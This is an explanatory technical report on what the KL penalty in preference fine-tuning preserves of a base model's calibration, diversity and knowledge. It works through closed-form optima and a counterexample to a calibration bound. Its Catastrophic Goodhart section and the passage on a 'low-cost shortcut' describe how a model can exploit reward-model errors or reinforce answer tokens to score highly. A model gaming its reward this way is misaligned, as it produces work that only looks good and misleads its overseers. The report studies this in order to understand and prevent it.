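# What the KL Penalty Preserves of a Base Model's Calibration, Diversity, Knowledge and Honesty about Uncertainty

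## What is the KL anchor, and what does a base model have to lose?

A KL penalty is a term in the objective for fine-tuning a language model that lowers the training score as the model's outputs become less like those of a frozen earlier version, the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty can be called a "KL anchor" because it ties the model to its starting point. Researchers at OpenAI were using the penalty by 2019 to fine-tune language models on human judgements, and most preference-based training still includes it.

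Practitioners often credit the anchor with preserving what the model gained in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The properties at stake are probabilities that match accuracy, varied outputs, factual knowledge, and honest signs of uncertainty. How well the anchor can preserve them depends on what the penalty measures, how much of each property the model had after pretraining, and which model serves as the reference.

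### The training stages

In pretraining, developers train a network on a very large body of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that came next. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush and goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009.

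Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on example conversations written by people or other models. The model learns the question-and-answer format from these examples. The datasets are much smaller than the pretraining text. InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, used about 13,000 prompts, and Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples.

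Preference training starts from judgements of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those judgements to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The language model then generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

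Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Tülu 3 was trained with RLVR on about 10,000 prompts as a finishing step, whereas RLVR was the central part of training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. According to Lambert, several developers now train a set of specialist models with SFT and long reinforcement learning runs, then distil them into one model.

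### How the penalty works

For two distributions P and Q over possible answers y, the divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all answers, and the result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Suppose a reference model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%, and fine-tuning changes the split to 90–10. With the trained model as P and the reference as Q, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), about 0.23 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), about 0.31 nats.

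The first of these is the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's own answers. Lambert gives it as the usual penalty. The forward KL averages over the reference model's answers. If training removes "Sydney", the forward KL is infinite, because an answer that the reference gives 40% of the time now has probability zero. The reverse KL is only ln(1/0.6), about 0.51 nats. If training instead moves 10% of the probability onto a string of gibberish that the reference would produce once in a million tries, and leaves the rest in proportion, the reverse KL is about 1.06 nats. So the usual penalty guards strongly against producing text the reference hardly ever would, and much more weakly against dropping text it often produces.

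Training then seeks the model π that does best on

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y an answer sampled from π, r the reward, and π_ref the reference. The KL coefficient β sets the price of divergence in units of reward: a larger β holds the model closer. (The best possible π has a simple closed form, which matters for what the anchor can guarantee.)

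Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so training software estimates the divergence from samples. The model being trained generates an answer, and the software records the log-probability that it and the reference model each assign to every token. The estimate for that answer is the sum of the differences, trained model minus reference. In the Australian example, a sampled "Canberra" gives ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 and a sampled "Sydney" gives ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. With β at 0.1, the penalty changes a reward of 1 for "Canberra" to 0.96 and a reward of 0 for "Sydney" to 0.14. A single estimate can be negative, but over many samples, with nine "Canberra" answers for every "Sydney", the average is the 0.23 nats computed above. These estimates also have statistical defects. They come only from training prompts, so the penalty does not directly measure how the model behaves on any others.

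Drift is the divergence between the trained model and the reference at the end of training, and it depends on more than the anchor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) found that runs with the same β could end with quite different amounts of drift, so for some experiments β was adjusted during training to reach a chosen amount. A model can also stay near the reference without an anchor, for example if training is short. The direction in which the model moves depends on the reward. When a fine-tuned model is overconfident or repetitive, the anchor, the amount of drift or the reward may be responsible, and comparing the model before and after training does not show which.

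Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acted as an entropy bonus, which kept the outputs spread out. It kept the model's text within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. In their story-continuation tasks, it also kept the text coherent, since the human judges were rating only style. Of the four properties in this report, only diversity was part of the original motive. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains why: without the penalty, the model that maximizes the reward objective produces only a small set of top-scoring sequences.

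### Four properties of a base model

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which a model gives 70% probability, 70% are right. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence misses accuracy by five percentage points on average. (The metric has known weaknesses.)

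Diversity is the spread of answers a model gives when sampled many times from the same prompt. Pretraining should produce it because the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives almost no probability to a continuation that occurs in the text, the loss is very large. Minimising this loss amounts to minimising the forward KL from the text to the model, which heavily penalises dropping an answer, as the "Sydney" case showed. A base model therefore has to cover the range of what people write, including bad writing.

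A base model learns facts because they help it predict text. It predicts the date after "Einstein was born on" better if its parameters encode the date. But its knowledge is patchy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can only memorize. A calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should answer at least 20% of birthday questions falsely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, observed that later training stages reduce such false answers but make the model somewhat less calibrated. Moving away from the base model is therefore not always worse for the user.

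Honesty about uncertainty concerns how a model describes its confidence in words, whereas calibration concerns its probabilities. A model may state its confidence as a number, hedge, or abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. The expression is honest if it matches the model's chance of being right. Pretraining teaches a model the language of uncertainty, because people often hedge and admit ignorance in text, but it does much less to make the model use that language accurately about itself.

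### Why pretraining yields calibration

Log loss, the −ln p above, is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting the true probability. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected loss of 0.61 nats and a forecast of 90% has 0.76. The difference of 0.15 nats is the forward KL from the truth to the forecast.

That would be enough if pretraining reached the lowest possible loss, but no real model does. Kalai and colleagues give an argument that needs only a local minimum. If A is the set of all strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, we can multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is again 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the share of probability that the model gives to A minus A's share of real text. If the model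 gives A 80% of its probability but A makes up 70% of real text, reducing s slightly lowers the loss. At a local minimum, no such improvement is possible, provided the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment, so the two shares must be equal.

This is a weak form of calibration. It concerns only one threshold, while the ECE covers the whole range of confidence. A model that knew nothing and spread its probability evenly over all strings would also be calibrated in this sense. This form of calibration also concerns whole strings, whereas a user cares whether the answer is right, however it is phrased.

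Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from strings to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group together all the phrasings of one answer ("Paris", "It's Paris") and prove that a model is calibrated over such groups exactly when no adjustment of a certain family would lower its loss. Whether pretraining finds those adjustments is a conjecture with partial proofs. They argue that it should when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it produces the first token. A model can plausibly do this when asked for a capital city, but not when the answer takes a long calculation, so the guarantee should fail there.

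Their experiments fit the prediction well. For each question they sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics. When the same models reasoned step by step on mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a small plurality of the samples.

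The best-known early evidence is from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and compared the probability they gave each letter with how often it was correct. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But it also depended on the question format, and both accuracy and calibration fell markedly when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

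Earlier models were less well calibrated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated on question answering and reported "a relatively emphatic no". Size may partly explain this, but Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration even in base models below a billion parameters, so the format and how confidence is measured probably matter too. For recent base models on short questions, calibration is about as well established as anything in this area, and is the clearest example of something fine-tuning could destroy.

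### What a base model lacks

The same models do badly when asked how sure they are. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence first from the probabilities of the answer letters, and then by proposing each of the four options in turn and asking the model for its confidence as a percentage. The base versions had the following ECE:

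| Base model | Probability of the answer letters | Percentage stated in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.52 |

We should expect something like this from the training objective. When a base model produces "I'm fairly sure" or "90%", it is predicting what a writer would put at that point, and the writer's confidence reflects what the writer knew. In the formal setting of Kalai and colleagues, each question has a fixed rate at which "I don't know" appears as the answer in the training text. A model that fits the text perfectly reproduces that rate, which doesn't depend on the gaps in the model's own knowledge.

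Much of the relevant information is nonetheless inside the model. Kadavath and colleagues trained an added output to predict whether a model would answer a given trivia question correctly. Its predictions were very well calibrated on trivia but often poor on other kinds of task, and even this limited success took extra training. Pretraining leaves a base model with good probabilities, wide coverage and a large but uneven stock of facts, but with little honesty about uncertainty in what it writes. The anchor cannot preserve most of the honesty users want, because the base model never had it.

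### The reference model is not the base model

The KL penalty measures distance from a reference model, which is rarely the base model. Lambert describes the reference as most often the instruction-tuned model (the model after SFT) and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. This has been true from the start. For their story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used a reference made by fine-tuning GPT-2 on books and then sharpening it with a sampling temperature of 0.7, which turns a 60–40 choice between two tokens into roughly 64–36.

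*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, states that its per-token penalty is taken "from the SFT model". OpenAI had trained that model for 16 passes over the demonstrations because the longer training improved reward scores and human ratings, even though loss on held-out examples rose after the first pass. The log-loss argument for calibration applies to a model at a minimum of the loss on the kind of text in question, and OpenAI had knowingly trained past that point before it applied the anchor. The paper also reports that preference training with the anchor still lowered performance on public benchmarks. To repair this, OpenAI added a separate term that raised the probability of pretraining text, which the anchor does not use.

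How much calibration SFT removes is less certain. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compares open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU and finds the tuned models visibly overconfident, whichever instruction dataset the developers used. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration stayed much closer to the base model's after SFT than after further training with DPO. Both findings can be right. SFT still trains on the log loss, so it should keep a model calibrated on text like the demonstrations if training stops before the model overfits. But exam questions may be quite unlike the demonstrations, and many SFT runs continue past that point.

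Some runs skip the SFT stage and start reinforcement learning from the base model itself. A KL penalty in these runs would be measured against the base model, but often they have no penalty. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained this way with β set to zero.

In the ordinary case, then, low drift shows only that a model is still close to its SFT version. Suppose the base model had the 60–40 split between "Canberra" and "Sydney", and SFT changed it to 90–10. A later run that stays at 90–10 has zero drift and no penalty, though it is 0.23 nats from the base model. A run that returned to the base model's 60–40 would have a penalty of 0.31 nats.

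## What does staying close to the reference model guarantee mathematically?

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty would preserve if training worked perfectly. Among answers that earn the same reward, the optimal model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities. But a small difference in reward can move a probability far from its calibrated value while adding only a fraction of a nat of KL divergence. A published theorem linking calibration error to KL divergence also fails for the standard definition of expected calibration error (ECE).

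### The best possible model

For a single prompt, training seeks the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

while adding up to 1. The appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation. One adds a multiplier λ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

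r(y) − β · [ ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants into one number Z gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

So the ideal model multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescales. For the reference that splits 60–40 between "Canberra" and "Sydney", with rewards of 1 and 0, a β of 0.56 produces the 90–10 split of the earlier example. At a β of 0.1, the ideal model answers "Canberra" 99.997% of the time. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

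Substituting π* back into the objective gives a second useful result. Any model π scores exactly

β · ln Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

A model that is d nats from the ideal one therefore loses only βd of reward. When β is small, closing that gap adds little reward, so training only weakly favors doing so.

### Is the ideal model a Bayesian update?

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the ideal model as the posterior. They show that the training objective is a standard one from variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution a model can represent.

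Without the penalty, the optimum keeps only the top-scoring answers, even when the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues consider this a flaw in the objective, partly because a model with a full distribution over answers also has uncertainty that can be measured and is often well calibrated. They also distinguish two ways fine-tuning can fail, one where the posterior is the wrong target and one where training doesn't reach it.

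In online discussion of the argument, some alignment researchers replied that the penalty is only an aid to optimisation. They argued that a model should usually give the output that looks best given the available information, and that there is no reason to randomise. Someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem can design the reward to favour attempts that work where the previous ones failed. These researchers accepted that the penalty helps during training, for much the same reasons that Ziegler and colleagues gave, but saw no value in closeness to web text itself. The other side answered that a reward may never capture a goal like telling the truth, in which case staying near existing data protects against a bad reward. They added that the posterior is the right target if the model's job is to predict the world.

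Much of this disagreement is about what the model is for. For calibration, the Bayesian side seems to have the better case, since a model that always gives its single best guess no longer expresses uncertainty in its probabilities. But the posterior isn't necessarily calibrated, because a Bayesian update keeps a calibrated prior calibrated only if the likelihood is right. Developers choose β to make training work, not to match how strong the reward is as evidence about the truth. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such choices.

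The result also describes a limit that real training may not approach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. It cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL but did not improve true quality. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, also limits how far the model moves at each step, whether or not the reward includes a penalty. A model kept close to the reference by early stopping or PPO's step limit need not end at the Bayesian posterior.

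### What equal rewards preserve

Dividing π* for one answer by π* for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, and the ratio is the same as in the reference model for any β above zero. This is the strongest preservation result that follows from the mathematics. Suppose a reference model solves a mathematics problem by one method in 9% of samples and by another in 1%, and gets it wrong in the other 90%. RLVR gives both methods a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. At a β of 0.1, the ideal model is almost always right, and it still uses the two methods in a 9-to-1 ratio.

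*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats the same fact as a problem, because the reference's bias against the rarer method persists and lowering β does not correct it. The paper shows that common settings, with a low β and equal verifiable rewards, tend to define a target concentrated on one kind of good answer, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a model with little variety. Whether this is preservation or collapse depends on whether one wants the reference's proportions or an even spread over all good answers.

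Both methods earn the same reward, so only the KL penalty maintains the 90–10 split, and in practice its effect is very weak. A model that always uses the first method has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, from the ideal. At a β of 0.001, this lowers its KL-penalized reward by about 0.0001, a difference that random variation between samples could easily hide.

The penalty also falls mostly on the improvement that training was meant to produce, rather than on the loss of variety. Raising accuracy from 10% to nearly 100%, with the two methods in their original proportions, produces a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Dropping the second method as well raises the divergence to ln(1/0.09), or 2.41 nats, so the loss of variety accounts for only about 4% of the total. To address this, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a conditional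 penalty that applies only to drift among the correct answers. It argues that the ordinary penalty also limits gains in reward.

### What unequal rewards destroy

When two answers have different rewards, the exponential factor dominates their relative probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, scoring 0.01 more than another answer multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, compared with the reference model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* (Lambert's lecture on regularisation), current practice is to use a small fixed β where there is a KL term at all.

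*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the reward term. Under idealised training, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with the difference in their rewards, and the KL term only opposes this change. This is consistent with the closed form, where nothing limits the log-ratio's growth without a penalty, but with one the growth should stop once the log-ratio has moved by the reward gap divided by β.

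The KL penalty gives a weak guarantee against losing an answer completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every option the reference allows, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few outputs. The first claim is right, but the second does not follow, because that probability can be very small. If rewards span a range of 1 and β is 0.1, the formula ensures only that each answer keeps at least 1/22,000 of its former probability. In the Canberra example, "Sydney" falls from 40% of samples to one in 33,000, which no practical amount of sampling would distinguish from collapse.

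Penalising the forward KL instead would soften the effect. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) solves the same problem for a broad class of divergences. With the forward KL, each reference probability is multiplied by β/(λ − r), where λ is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. If the reference model splits 70–30 between two answers, the 70% answer gets 1 more reward, and β is 0.1, the ideal model gives the minority answer 2.8%, compared with 0.002% under the usual penalty. But GX-Chen and colleagues warn that training with a forward-KL penalty does not necessarily cover all the good answers either, because it has a different target distribution, which can concentrate probability in its own ways.

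### Preferences raised to a power

In RLHF, the rewards come from comparisons. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))). If 80% of judges prefer y₁, the reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this into the closed form. For two possible answers, where a share p of raters prefers y, the optimum under RLHF or DPO is

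π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

The usual β is reported to be between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds implied by the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If raters prefer one answer 80–20, the reference model favors neither, and β is 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰, about a million to one. The model then gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. It would reproduce the 80–20 split only if β were 1.

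Slocum and colleagues explain the result by splitting the penalty into two parts:

−KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H(π) − H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, which is larger when its answers are more spread out. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the trained model produces answers that are improbable under the reference model. In the KL penalty, a single coefficient β weights both. An alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own coefficient α, and the optimum becomes π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α), up to rescaling.

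Suppose the reference model assigns y a 10% probability, while 80% of raters prefer it. With the ordinary penalty at a β of 1, the trained model produces y 31% of the time, because the reference's probabilities carry full weight. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, it produces y 76% of the time, close to the raters' 80%.

Diversity is lost because β is small relative to the rewards, in an objective that can't encourage spread without also encouraging resemblance to the reference. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty itself, but removing the penalty would leave no diversity at all. Sharpening can also help when raters disagree because of noise, since giving extra weight to the majority then corrects errors, as a vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this is probably noise.

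### How cheaply a calibrated probability changes

The same formula applies to factual answers. Suppose that on a set of questions, a reference model gives 70% to one answer and 30% to the other, and the favoured answer is right 70% of the time. The reward model scores the favoured answer 0.2 higher, perhaps because it sounds more familiar. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means judges prefer the favoured answer 55% of the time, which is close to indifference.

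At a β of 0.1, the odds of 7 to 3 grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the ideal model's confidence is 94.5%. It is still right 70% of the time, so it is now overconfident by more than 24 percentage points. The divergence is

0.945 · ln(0.945/0.7) + 0.055 · ln(0.055/0.3) ≈ 0.19 nats

In the objective, the change raises the reward by 0.049 and adds a KL penalty of 0.1 × 0.19, or 0.019. A larger β would limit the rise in confidence, but β must be about 0.8 or more to keep the ideal model's confidence at 75% or below. The table gives the ideal model's confidence for other values of β, starting from 70% each time.

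| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.2% | 72.1% | 86.4% |
| 0.05 | 71.0% | 79.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 74.0% | 94.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 99.998% | over 99.99% |

In Bayesian terms, one vote from a judge who picks the true answer 55% of the time justifies raising a probability from 70% to 74%, which is what a β of 1 does. A β of 0.1 makes the update that ten such judges would justify if they voted independently and all agreed. Without evidence that strong, the model ends up overconfident, even though the optimisation succeeded and the drift is small.

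### A bound on calibration error, and a counterexample

The example shows how much damage a given drift can do. A guarantee would have to run the other way and cap the damage for any drift of that size. Wang and colleagues state such a theorem:

ECE(trained) − ECE(reference) ≤ average over prompts of 2 · √(2 · KL)

The proof first shows that calibration error changes by at most four times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(KL/2), so calibration error changes by at most 4√(KL/2) = 2√(2·KL).

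Even if the theorem holds, it constrains the ECE only when the divergence is very small. The ECE never exceeds 1, and the right-hand side reaches 1 when the divergence is 1/8 of a nat. Above that, the theorem adds no constraint, so it doesn't limit the ECE at the 0.19 nats in the example. Guaranteeing that the ECE rises by no more than 0.05 would require a divergence below about 0.0003 nats.

And for the ordinary ECE, which groups answers by confidence, the theorem is false. Take two yes-or-no questions, one whose true answer is yes and one whose true answer is no. A model that gives 50% to each answer on both questions is perfectly calibrated: at 50% confidence, it is right half the time. Now let training lower the probability of each true answer to 49%. Every answer with 49% is true and every answer with 51% is false, so both groups miss by 51 points and the ECE is 0.51. The divergence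 on each question is

0.49 · ln(0.49/0.5) + 0.51 · ln(0.51/0.5) ≈ 0.0002 nats

The theorem would allow a rise of only 0.04.

The first step of the appendix proof is wrong because it conditions on the individual question before comparing confidence with accuracy. The rest of the proof is therefore about pointwise error, which is how far the model's probabilities are from the truth on each question separately. In the counterexample, pointwise error rises from 0.50 to 0.51, well within the bound. But pointwise error doesn't measure calibration, since a model that gives 70–30 splits and whose favoured answer is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero and a pointwise error of 0.42. Wang and colleagues did find in experiments that a larger β limited the rise in calibration error, so the tendency may be real even though the theorem does not establish it.

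The counterexample needs questions that are almost exactly tied and training that pushes against the truth on nearly all of them. If training moved the probabilities up or down at random, true and false answers would mix in both groups and the ECE would be about 0.01. A reward that favours popular misconceptions could push in a consistent direction, but few sets of questions consist only of ties.

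### Does a smoother measure restore the guarantee?

Part of the problem is the ECE, which can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the model. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with nearly the same pair of questions, but nudges the probabilities towards the truth instead of away from it. Sorting confidences into bins, the usual remedy, does not reliably help. In the paper's example, the binned ECE is either zero or about one half, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

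They recommend measures that change gradually, and one of these is the smooth calibration error. Let v be the model's probability that a statement is true, and let t be 1 if it is true and 0 if not. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of

average of w(v) · (t − v)

over all functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope no steeper than 1. Without the limit on slope, the formula gives the ECE, because w can be +1 at 49% and −1 at 51%. With the limit, w can differ by only 0.02 between those two points. Applied to the probability of "yes" in the counterexample, the smooth error goes from 0 to 0.005.

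This does restore a bound. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) proves that the smooth error changes by at most twice the average change in the model's probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, Pinsker's inequality limits that average change to √(KL/2), so the smooth error can change by at most √(2·KL). This bound is informative up to a KL of half a nat, four times the limit for Wang and colleagues' version. It is still not very reassuring, because a KL of 0.05 nats is enough to move a probability from 50% to nearly 66%, and the bound guarantees a smooth error within 0.05 of the reference's only if the KL is at most 0.00125 nats.

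The bound also depends on fixing the statement in advance, as in "the answer is yes". Researchers more often score a language model on whichever answer it ranks first, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Before training, the model in the counterexample is tied between "yes" and "no" on both questions. If we break ties by taking "yes", it is right on one of them. After training, it gives its top answer 51% on each question and is wrong both times. Its confidence has barely changed but its accuracy has fallen from one half to zero, so even the smooth error is 0.51. Smoothing over confidence cannot help when a tiny change alters which answer ranks first. Wang and colleagues' own definition avoids this problem by sampling an answer in proportion to its probability, which gives a smooth error of about 0.015.

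The jump can also affect people who act on the model's answers. Gopalan and Hu measure the most someone could lose by trusting a model's probabilities as they stand, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. In the counterexample, someone who bets on the answer the model rates more likely goes from winning half the time to never winning, while the best use of the same probabilities would win every time. The loss is 1, close to the upper limit of 1.02. The smooth error changes little with small drift partly because it doesn't count losses of this kind.

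### Prompts and tokens that the penalty barely covers

These bounds all use the divergence on the question being asked, but developers normally see a figure that is summed over tokens and averaged over training prompts.

A small average KL divergence still allows a large change on a small topic. If 1% of prompts concern medicine and the model does not drift on the others, an average of 0.01 nats allows 1 nat on the medical prompts, enough to turn an answer with a 37% probability into a certainty. A topic missing from the training prompts has no weight in the average, but its answers can still change. The closed form assumes that the model can set its probabilities for each prompt independently, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on programming questions can alter the answers to medical ones.

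A similar problem arises within a single answer because the divergence is summed over tokens. Suppose a model adopts a new style and diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, or 5 nats over a 500-token response. If the probability of the token that states the final answer also rises from 70% to 94.5%, that adds 0.19 nats, less than 4% of the total. Making that token certain would add ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, however long the response is. A very small total would still protect the answer, since the divergence over final answers can't exceed the divergence over whole responses. But a change in wording alone makes the total many times larger than that.

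*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses this asymmetry in a form of RLVR without answer keys, which rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. The model can earn the reward by making its reasoning identical every time, but if that changes a constant fraction of the tokens, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. Training can instead reinforce the answer tokens directly, which the paper calls a "low-cost shortcut". The paper proposes removing those tokens from both the reward signal and the penalty, so that the model can become more consistent only through its reasoning.

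The same arithmetic suggests that the KL penalty should protect fluency strongly but calibration very little. Incoherent text would increase the KL divergence at almost every token, while a change to a calibrated probability may affect only one.

### When low drift permits unlimited reward

The closed form also assumes that Z is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. For these rewards, Z is infinite for every β, so no ideal model exists.

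Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such a reward, some models achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To construct such a model, they pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward then rises by about c or more, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A model that gets a reward above one million on one answer in 100,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains at least 10 in average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

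If the extreme scores are errors in the reward model, the trained model is no more useful than the reference, even though it scores highly and has barely drifted. Its calibration and diversity would be nearly intact, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 are unchanged. But the penalty would have failed at its other purpose, which is to stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" also proves that the optimal model's true quality grows without limit as β falls, provided that the reward errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and that true quality has no upper limit. The paper treats independence as doubtful in practice, and concludes that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards.

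Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found results mostly consistent with light tails. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A model that gave the best input they found as 1% of its answers would diverge from the reference model by more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it cannot rule out heavier tails elsewhere. They also think ordinary training would more likely raise the reward and the divergence together than find one of these solutions with high reward and low divergence. A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 of RLVR, prevents the problem.

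## Does the anchor keep outputs diverse?

At the strengths developers normally use, the KL penalty preserves some of the variety a model had after SFT, but the model still loses much of it. In the few preference-training experiments that vary β, a larger value preserves more variety but reduces reward somewhat. Researchers disagree about why models lose so much variety despite the penalty, and some blame the penalty itself.

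### Variety lost in preference training

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic measurement of output diversity. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using a KL penalty against the SFT model (β = 0.05). For instruction following, they used existing models trained in a similar way. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and scored each set on how many distinct word sequences it contained, how similar the outputs were in meaning, and how often they contradicted one another.

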